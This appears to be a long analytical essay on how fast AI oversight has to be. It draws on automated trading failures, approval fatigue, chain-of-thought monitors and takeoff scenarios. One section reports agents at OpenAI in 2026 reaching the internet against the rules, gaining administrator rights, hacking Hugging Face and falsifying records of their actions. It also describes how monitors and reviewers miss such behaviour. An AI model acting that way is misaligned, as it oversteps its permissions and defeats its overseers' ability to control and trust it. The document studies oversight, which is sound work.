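Jang suggests that people recognise intelligence mainly when it acts at human speeds, much as their eyes detect only some wavelengths. Balsa trees, for example, grow straight up on hollow trunks until they are the tallest, then spread their leaves and shade their neighbours. This looks like a strategy only in a time-lapse film. Jang's idea therefore implies that slow behaviour can be dangerous too, because an overseer could miss a pattern whose parts are too far apart in time.

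The comparison with light is misleading in one way, because an AI agent works on several timescales. It may begin its answer after half a second, write 100 tokens per second and work on the same project for a week. An overseer who can't keep up with the tokens may still have plenty of time to follow the project, provided that any harm the agent does happens slowly.

### People as the ones to be protected

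The critics do show that the everyday meaning of "real time" relies on an unstated standard. "Sudden" does too, because whether a change is sudden depends on who is supposed to notice it.

Taking the human observer as the standard for "real time" doesn't make that standard arbitrary or irrelevant. The deadline for inflating an airbag depends on how long a passenger's body takes to travel forward in a crash, even though the passenger doesn't have to perceive or decide anything. In AI oversight, people are the ones who may be harmed and often the ones who have to notice the danger and act. A machine can take over some of the noticing and acting, as an airbag does, but it should still protect the same people.

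This suggests a way to use the engineers' definition for oversight. Let *H* be the clock time from the start of an action until nobody can prevent its harmful effect. With *D* for the detection lag and *R* for the response time, people oversee the action in real time if

*D* + *R* ≤ *H*.

Under this condition, a person who takes an hour to respond is overseeing a process in real time if its effects can't occur for a day, but a person who responds within a second is not if the damage takes only a tenth of a second. If a transition does its harm only at the end, *H* equals its length *T*, and the transition is sudden if its overseers miss the deadline. A company can meet the deadline by shortening *D* and *R* or by delaying the action, which lengthens *H*.

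### Watching, reviewing and setting limits in advance

European law gives no exact figure for "real time". The EU AI Act defines "real-time" identification of people at a distance, such as by their faces, as identification "without a significant delay". The definition includes short delays so that users can't escape the rules by adding a pause. What counts as a significant delay depends on the purpose. Police searching a crowd for a suspect, for example, need the answer before the suspect walks away.

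Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Readers easily picture someone watching a dashboard, ready to press the stop button. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish this arrangement from others by when the person can affect the outcome.

- In synchronous oversight, a person monitors the system as it works and can intervene before an output takes effect.
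- In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews the system's work periodically, for example in daily logs or weekly audits, and corrects its future behaviour.
- In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits, permissions or other parameters before the system acts, and revises them in the light of what it does.

Baum and Laux count oversight as synchronous if the person can stop each decision before it takes effect, however quickly or slowly the person reacts. If a system holds its decisions until somebody has reviewed the day's batch, the oversight is still synchronous, with some latency. By the same reasoning, watching a live screen is not synchronous oversight of anything too fast to stop. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, where the driver may see everything but have no chance to intervene.

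Baum and Laux also distinguish a required approval, without which a process can't proceed, from a right of veto, which lets a person stop a process that otherwise continues. The difference matters most when the machine is fast. Suppose an agent displays a 500-word script and runs it after 30 seconds unless somebody objects. Reading the script takes two minutes, so the veto is almost worthless. If the script can't run without approval, the reader can take two minutes or two hours, and the agent's speed no longer matters for that step.

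Asynchronous oversight lets people review fast processes at their own pace, but only afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. If every student had one conversation a week, that minimum would cover about a quarter of the conversations.

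The assistant answered students as they worked, but the tutors' comments changed its behaviour only once during the study, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. Such a review can stop the assistant from repeating a bad explanation to later students, but it comes too late for the student who has already received it. That may be acceptable for a statistics exercise, which a tutor can correct in class, but it doesn't protect against a single irreversible action.

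When an action is too fast to stop, as with the emergency braking, people have to influence it beforehand. The driver can't approve each use of the brakes but may be able to adjust how sensitive the system is. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents need this form of oversight even when their individual actions are slow enough to follow. They imagine an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, processing dozens of items per hour.

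At 40 items per hour, the agent acts every 90 seconds, which is very slow relative to human perception. But if the leader spent a minute checking each action, the checks would take 40 minutes of every hour, and delegating the work would save her little time. If she read a weekly summary instead, she might notice a harmful pattern, such as the agent repeatedly turning away students who need help, only after it had done damage. The problem here is the number of actions and their combined effect, rather than the speed of each one.

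Baum and colleagues propose that the leader write down the agent's rules, her own priorities and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. She would later inspect its records and revise these instructions. A human secretary would need fewer instructions because he would know the customs of the workplace, and he could explain why a particular message mattered if she asked. The leader can't rely on either with an AI agent, so she has to state much more explicitly.

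That demand is also the main weakness of the proposal. The leader may fail to foresee a situation, the agent may misread or ignore an instruction, or the records may not show what went wrong. Baum and colleagues recognise these possible failures and the danger that written rules will give only an illusion of control. They therefore treat anticipatory oversight as an addition to live intervention and later review. The rules can themselves specify when a person has to step in.

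They also argue that it can count as human oversight under Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more doubtful about the law itself. They find its approach to oversight poorly suited to agents meant to work largely independently of people, and they point out that many agents may not qualify as high-risk. European lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so companies have some time before they have to show what oversight "while in use" means for an agent.

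A rule set in advance can let people oversee some very fast actions as they happen. For example, a company could let its agents run most scripts freely but have separate software hold any script that deletes more than 100 records until an employee approves it. The deletion would still take a tenth of a second, but *H* would now include the whole wait for approval. However, if nobody had thought to make the rule cover overwriting, an agent could still destroy the same data by replacing every entry with a blank.

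## When people fail to notice or respond in time

The third premise of the argument from speed is that people cannot notice or stop a process that takes less time than their detection lag and response time combined. Taken literally, this applies to slow processes as well as fast ones, so the reason people are late matters. Automated share trading has produced events that ended before anyone could have reacted. By contrast, AI agents at OpenAI broke their developers' rules for weeks in the summer of 2026, at a pace that people could have followed if they had looked.

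### The control gap

When a process moves faster than its controllers can follow and correct it, they have to act on old information. Sandberg compares this to steering a boat. A helmsman who reacts too slowly turns too far, then turns back, and the boat sways from side to side.

A small calculation shows that delay alone can cause this. Suppose that a boat is 10 metres to the right of its course. Once a minute, the helmsman moves it sideways by the whole error shown on an instrument whose reading is *d* minutes old. If *e*(*t*) is the error after *t* minutes, then

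*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − *d*).

With an up-to-date reading, the boat is back on course after one minute. With a reading one minute old, it overshoots and keeps swinging between 10 metres left and 10 metres right. With a reading two minutes old, the swings grow from 20 metres left to 40 metres right, then 70 metres left. Moving the boat by only a quarter of the measured error each time brings it back on course with either delay, though it takes several minutes longer.

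That remedy works only if the process leaves time for caution. Sandberg writes that a controller that can't follow the process at all tends to "fall off", sometimes with catastrophic results, and a system that worked well can suddenly do more harm than good. If the controller and the process speed up together, the controller can follow the process as well as before.

Sandberg also gives the example of an empire, which loses a province if rebels there can raise an army before the capital hears of the revolt and its soldiers arrive. This is the condition *T* < *D* + *R*, where *T* is the time the rebels need. Empires dealt with the problem by letting local governors act at once, which is also the idea behind automatic controls. However, a governor with an army may rebel too.

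Sometimes people notice at once and still have too little time to respond. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which Sandberg thinks is just enough for a telephone call between the two governments. A missile takes five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi.

### How much happens before anyone notices

The number of actions that a process completes before anyone notices it is its rate multiplied by the detection lag:

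*N* = *r* × *D*.

If a faulty program deletes 1,000 records per second and somebody notices after 10 seconds, it has already deleted 10,000. If an agent wrongly changes one record per minute and nobody checks for a week, it changes 10,080. The program is 60,000 times faster, but the two damage about the same number of records.

The process completes *r* × (*D* + *R*) actions before people stop it, where *R* is the response time. If an agent becomes ten times faster, a person who used to check it once a day has to check it every 2.4 hours to keep *N* the same.

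*N* measures harm well when each action does a little damage, but not when a single action could be disastrous, because the first such action may come while *N* is still small.

### Trading faster than anyone can react

Automated trading became possible in the 1990s. Around 2000 trades took seconds, and by 2010 they took milliseconds. Programs that trade this fast have no time to check whether a signal is true. Sandberg recounts that in October 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier, and the price of oil jumped. A program may lose money by ignoring a false signal once other programs have reacted to it.

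In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for price movements too short for people to have taken part in. They searched millisecond-by-millisecond records of American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash if a price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. In one, a share lost 14 per cent of its price in 25 milliseconds. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that he is in trouble.

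Johnson and colleagues also found that the pattern of event sizes changed below a threshold duration, somewhere between 650 and 950 milliseconds. They interpret this as a transition to a market where only machines trade. In their model, programs with little time to process information can choose among only a few strategies, so many choose the same one and push the price in the same direction. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon dispute this cause. They examined similar crashes in the four most volatile months of the period and blamed American trading rules, in particular a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once. Whatever the cause, the events were too fast for anyone to intervene before they ended.

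The best-known failure of automated trading began on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when an American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The trading volume rose, so the selling program sold faster.

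The futures price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down by about 9 per cent at its lowest point. Most prices recovered within half an hour. Economists dispute how much of this "flash crash" was due to that one sale. The crash fits one of Sandberg's descriptions of how control fails, in which every part does what its owner wanted but the system as a whole goes wrong.

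Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost control of its trading program on 1 August 2012. Technicians had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, an order meant for the new software set off an old, disused function. In about 45 minutes, the firm made four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

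The program made nearly 1,500 trades per second. In the roughly 200 milliseconds a person needs for a simple reaction, it would have made about 300 trades, less than 0.01% of the total. Almost all the damage happened while people were working out what was wrong, which took much longer.

In the hour and a half before trading opened that day, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because the firm did not treat such messages as alarms. As the losses mounted, technicians, like the helmsman, made a large correction based on a wrong idea of where the problem was. They removed the new software from the seven servers on which it worked properly, and the fault spread to those as well.

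### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far, helped to end the flash crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to read a screen and make a decision, so the pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another.

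The pause applied only to futures, however. Shares kept trading, some for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The circuit breaker for the whole share market never tripped because it required a larger fall.

Sandberg considers circuit breakers a good solution within a small domain, provided they measure the right thing. A badly chosen measure can cause false alarms or miss real trouble. For example, a rule based on trading volume and price may miss a subtler sign, such as prices that used to move independently starting to move together. Sandberg's main objection is that breakers stop only the events somebody described in advance, which creates "a false sense of security".

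Automatic limits on trading have both failed to stop errors and caused problems of their own. Knight Capital kept losing money for 45 minutes because limits on share prices did not limit how much one firm could buy by mistake. Knight had a cap on its total holdings that would have stopped the trading much sooner if it had been connected to the trading program. After the flash crash, regulators added circuit breakers for individual shares and funds. On 24 August 2015 these caused nearly 1,300 trading halts, which made it harder for traders to work out what many funds were worth.

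### The OpenAI agents, May to July 2026

OpenAI was training and testing new models in the spring and summer of 2026, and intended many of the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents found ways around both restrictions. During a test of hacking skills in July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report give the dates.

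| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on an improvised message board | No recorded notice |
| 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on an internal service | An alert on 27 June; staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
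| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | An alert on 5 July; staff took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board, a day after testing resumed | No recorded notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert at 12:03 UTC |
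| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or about nine per minute. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look at them all.

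Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages on a board that should not have existed. Anyone who opened the board that night could have seen within a minute that something was wrong, without reading every message.

The break-in lasted about two days, or roughly 1.7 million perceptual moments. It began on a Saturday and was largely over by early Monday. OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days after the break-in started and concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own computers. The victim found out about the break-in before OpenAI did. By the condition *T* < *D* + *R*, the break-in was sudden for OpenAI by a wide margin, although no part of it required superhuman speed to escape notice.

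The length of the earlier detection lag depends on who is counted as responsible. The internal team saw the message board about two weeks after the first message. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know of the board, or did not grasp its significance, when they dealt with the failure of 5 July. For them, the lag was more than two months.

Response time also mattered. On 27 June responders connected the alert to the hacking test and its message board, but the test continued. On 19 July the agents were still extending their access to OpenAI's computers almost five hours after the alert. Responders removed the agents' administrator accounts and closed the message board early the next day.

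OpenAI already had software that could have shortened these delays. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI system reads an agent's written reasoning and its actions, and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says that the monitoring it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. In an early experiment, the automatic reviewer in its coding product flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

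These claims are plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But they are judgements made after the incident, about a monitor that OpenAI had extended in response to it. OpenAI acknowledges that, for its review of past records, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. An alert might also not have been enough, because people received one on 27 June and let the test run.

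### Why overseers miss things

Checking more often does not help much if people fail to recognise the problems they see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects decades of research on automation to AI agents and concludes that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces long records faster than anyone can study them. It also asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. With less practice at the task, they also lose the skill they would need to take over, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

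Even a reviewer who never tires can fall behind when there are too many actions to check. Suppose a team of agents produces 60 actions per hour that need checking, and a reviewer can check 50. At the end of an eight-hour day the reviewer is 80 actions behind, which is more than an hour and a half of work. After a five-day week the backlog is a full working day. The detection lag grows even though the agents have not become any faster. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many agents work together.

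The largest test of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

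The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. But real users approve 97 per cent of such requests. Most are harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which is more telling. Plans come up less often than single commands and are easier to judge, and people do seem to read them.

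People also miss errors for reasons other than fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to help. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code that passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

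People who found the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Programming experience helped, but experience with AI agents did not. Seeing a visible failure just beforehand may have made people more careful for a short time. They caught half of the hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a task without faults came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades so quickly.

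People can look at code without noticing a fault in it. Every participant in the study looked at the code with no deadline and no flood of requests, and most still let a fault through in the first round. An overseer who keeps up with an agent by spending half as long on each item may therefore shorten the official review time while increasing the time it actually takes to detect a fault.

Many organisations depend on such reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. In 68 per cent of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Short tasks make oversight easier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers, found that most tasks were small enough for the developers to check the work afterwards instead of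 monitoring it live. A survey of longer tasks might find worse oversight.

Attackers could also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary that they will accept because they trust the system.

### Monitors that run at machine speed

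Software can do the checking when people are too slow and tire too easily. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic monitor blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. The human testers stopped only six commands that the monitor had let through, so adding their judgement to the monitor's would have raised the share caught to 89.6 per cent.

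Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version in which some actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a language model first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags an action as potentially dangerous, it examines the action again with written reasoning. The model receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Each action waits until its check is finished, so the model doesn't have to be faster than the agent.

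The automatic monitor's full process raised fewer false alarms than its quick stage alone, but missed more real cases. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent and the full process 0.4 per cent. The full process missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6 per cent for the quick stage alone. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

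Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a person reviews everything the monitor flags. At the rates for the full process, the person would see about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, few enough to study carefully. About two dangerous actions would go ahead unseen. If the company used only the quick stage, it would miss fewer dangerous actions, but the person would face about 850 false alarms and soon be as tired as before.

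An automatic monitor therefore lets people oversee much more than they could alone, but someone must first check that it is running and then decide how far to trust it. OpenAI's monitors could read the agents' reasoning at any speed, but nobody had switched them on for the tests that mattered. A monitor that covers most of a company's work may also make people less careful about the rest.

Monitors share the weakness of circuit breakers, though to a lesser degree. A language model can recognise a danger that nobody described exactly, which a price limit can't, but it may still misjudge whether an action was allowed. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The person who gave the instruction would usually know what they had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes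 changes to important systems themselves.

The records a monitor relies on may also be false. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. METR's three investigators had only a few days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

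People can test a monitor at their own pace, even if they can't keep up with what it monitors, by planting dangerous actions and counting how many it catches. The safety organisation Apollo Research did this with Anthropic's monitor in a two-week trial, and after improvements the monitor's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so this is good evidence that a monitor can deal with more than a fixed list of events. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would catch an agent that finds a kind of attack nobody on the test team has thought of, as the agents at OpenAI did.

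### Which human delay matters most

The cases differ mainly in how early people had a warning and how long they took to act on it.

| Event | How long it lasted | When people first had a warning | What allowed it to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast crash in a share price | Under 1.5 seconds | After it was over | Nobody could react in time |
| Flash crash in futures | 4.5 minutes | While prices were falling | Too little time to find the cause |
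| Knight Capital's trading | 45 minutes | An hour and a half before it began | Nobody read the emails as alarms, and staff then misjudged the fault |
| OpenAI agents' use of message boards and the internet | About two months, with interruptions | After about two weeks | The warning did not lead anyone to stop the tests |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | About two days | For OpenAI, after more than eight days | No monitor covered the tests |

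Only the ultrafast crashes depended on the limits of human perception and reaction. In the longer events, the most important delay was between the first visible sign and a decision by somebody with the authority to stop the process. That delay includes both detection lag and response time, and in organisations most of it often comes from getting information from the person who sees the sign to the person who can act. At Knight and OpenAI, a rule about what to do with an alert would have helped much more than faster reading.

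OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At nine messages per minute, the agents could have posted about 540 messages in that hour instead of more than 70,000.

An hour would have been enough time to respond to a break-in that took two days, and probably to one ten times as fast, which would take about five hours. A break-in a hundred times as fast would be over in about half an hour, before the staff had to decide anything. They would be too late even if everyone followed the rule. Only a control that acted without the staff, or held the agents back until the staff answered, could stop it.

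## What a sudden transition is, and how gradual change can look sudden

Before OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face, they had to become good at hacking, and people had to give them computers to work on. The phrase "transition to autonomous agency" can refer to any of these changes, which take very different amounts of time.

### Three kinds of transition

A model can gain an ability during training, such as working towards a goal for hours without help. People can grant a system more freedom, for instance by letting it run commands without asking. A system can also act beyond what people have allowed.

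| What changes | Usual clock time | What mainly sets the pace | Effect of faster thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gains an ability in training | Weeks to months | Computing power and data | Indirect |
| People grant a system more freedom | One decision | The people who decide | None |
| A system acts beyond what people allowed | Minutes to weeks | The system's thinking and its waits | Direct |

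Developers spread a training run over thousands of chips, so how long it takes depends mostly on how much they can compute in parallel. Faster text generation helps when a model is trained on graded tasks, but developers can also run many attempts at once.

A better model doesn't automatically become more reliable or influential, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how control over AI might fail. It doesn't automatically get more freedom either, because somebody has to connect it to tools and accounts. An administrator can do that in a second, but the detection lag is zero because the responsible person made the change. The lag can be long if somebody else made it. For example, an employee may give an agent an administrator's password to save time and tell nobody, and the company may find out months later.

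Fast thinking directly shortens only the time that a system exceeding its limits takes to act, and that system must still wait for networks, tools and people.

The three kinds can follow one another. Suppose a model learns to get around access controls during two months of training, and nobody tests for this. A month later, a manager relies on tests of the previous model and lets agents work on the company's servers. One night an agent changes its own permissions in four minutes. People had four minutes to stop the agent, but a test or a stricter rule during the previous three months could have prevented the problem.

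### Sudden for whom?

Detection lag and response time depend on the observer, so the same event can be sudden for one observer and not for another. The two-day break-in at Hugging Face ended before OpenAI noticed it, but it would have been slow for software that checked every action.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard takes a whole day to say hello to another tree, so two hobbits struggle to get him to defend his forest in time. The army cutting down the forest works at an ordinary pace, so its attack seems sudden only to someone as slow as Treebeard.

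*Superintelligence 6*, part of the reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book, summarises his scenarios for the rise of superintelligence, which also differ in how much time people have to respond. In a slow takeoff, machines take decades or centuries to get from human-level intelligence to far beyond it. In a moderate takeoff they take months or years, and in a fast one minutes to days. Governments could pass and revise several laws during a slow takeoff. A law that took as long as the EU's AI Act would come too late for many moderate takeoffs, though officials could still hold emergency meetings. In a fast takeoff, people would have to rely mostly on measures they had prepared beforehand.

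These scenarios describe growth in ability and leave open what people allow the machine to do. Bostrom models the growth as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects that once AI reaches human level, effort will rise and recalcitrance will probably fall, so he thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. For example, a new human-level system could quickly learn a lot by reading the whole internet.

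The guide's summary calls this argument unconvincing. A comment below it questions why developers would not have used such a useful source earlier. Language models support this objection, because their developers trained them on huge amounts of internet text from the start. Another comment suggests that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so the gain would come all at once when a system learned to read. The same comment concedes that this doesn't explain why the ability to read would arrive so suddenly.

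In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) compares what two groups would see if computing power grew explosively. The insiders are minds running as software in a virtual world, and the outsiders are people watching from the real one. If the insiders and their virtual world sped up equally, the insiders couldn't tell unless they could look out at the real world, which would seem to slow down.

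The outsiders see the virtual world speed up until they can't follow it. For a while they can record events and replay them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. If events happen ten times too fast to follow, people who watch the recordings without a break have seen only one day's events after ten days, and after 100 days they are 90 days behind. Eventually even their recording equipment is too slow, and they can measure only rough statistical properties.

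Hutter quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that shows how far the views of insiders and outsiders can diverge. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. These insiders experience steady progress, because each doubling takes two years of their own time. By the outsiders' clocks, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and the tenth about 34 hours, so they see an explosion that is over within four years. This is not a realistic forecast, because factories still have to build the faster computers.

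Hutter also argues that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. Faster chips, for example, made GPT-5.6 Sol faster but gave it no new abilities. A mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't can think longer about each thing it observes, but it gets less new information per hour of its own time, so its decisions are better reasoned but less well informed.

In Hutter's most extreme case, the outsiders see only noise, because information compressed as far as possible looks random. Today's AI agents are far from that point, since people could read the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another.

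### How testing can make smooth growth look like a jump

Growth can look sudden even when it is perfectly smooth, if people rarely measure it. Suppose an ability doubles every *d* months and people test it every *t* months. Between two tests it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If an ability is tested every three months, it grows 1.4-fold between tests when it doubles every six months and 8-fold when it doubles every month. Growth is smooth in both cases, but the faster growth will look like a jump to anyone who sees only the test results.

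Measured doubling times lie between these extremes or close to them. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, one measure Anthropic uses is the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete alone, based on how long people take to do them. That length was doubling every seven months in March 2025 and about every four months by 2026.

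| Doubling time | Growth between monthly tests | Growth between tests every three months | Growth between yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 4-fold |
| 4 months | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 month | 2-fold | 8-fold | 4,096-fold |

Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, could reliably complete tasks that take people four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours, 180 times as long. Somebody who had tested only these two models would have seen a sudden jump, although Anthropic released several models in between.

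Lawmakers see even larger jumps. If AI ability doubled every seven months, it would grow about 48-fold in the three years and three months that the AI Act took to become law, or about 860-fold if it doubled every four months.

An overseer can allow for this by setting an alarm below the level that would be dangerous. Suppose a company wants to act before its models can complete tasks of 24 hours alone, and it needs *R* months to respond once a test sets off the alarm. The ability may have passed the alarm level just after the previous test. To be safe, the company has to set the alarm at

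24 hours / 2^((*t* + *R*)/*d*).

If tests run every three months and a response takes a month, the alarm should be set at about 15 hours of work when the ability doubles every six months, but at 90 minutes when it doubles every month. A model that can do 90 minutes of work may be useful and harmless, so managers would be tempted to ignore an alarm set that low. They could set it higher if they tested more often and responded faster.

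*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, concludes that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. It recommends tracking several indicators continuously, as financial firms do, to detect breaks in a trend instead of only extending it. But even with more frequent testing, if an ability grows by a tenth in a month, ordinary variation in the test scores may hide the change.

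### Do abilities appear abruptly in training?

These calculations assume that abilities grow smoothly, an assumption researchers have disputed for several years. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked but which seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic or unscrambling words, small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues warned, also in 2022, that if abilities can appear without notice as models grow, dangerous ones can too.

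Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of scoring method could create the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores rose sharply while models' probabilities for each correct token improved smoothly.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has to write an answer of ten tokens, gets each one right with probability *p*, and earns credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, its score is

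*p*^10.

When *p* rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the score rises from 0.1 to 11 per cent. When *p* reaches 95 per cent, the score is 60 per cent. Someone who watches only the score sees almost no change for a long time and then a steep climb.

The reply is reassuring about forecasting, because anyone who tracks *p* can predict the steep rise. It is less reassuring about safety, because some real-world tasks are also all-or-nothing. If breaking into a computer takes ten steps and one failed step ends the attempt, an agent's success rate would rise just as steeply, even if the agent improved smoothly at each step.

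More recent research finds that the choice of score explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside models, cites several studies from 2024 to 2026 that observed sharp changes during single training runs. The changes appeared in scores that can change gradually, in a model's errors on individual examples, and in its internal workings. According to the review, it is still an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works.

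*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities arose sharply during training even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct token. The timing was partly random, varying between training runs that differed only in their random starting values and between steps within a run. Intervening in a few attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use, could also bring out an ability before it appeared on its own. This is good evidence that these abilities depend on a specific internal mechanism and are not just a product of the scoring.

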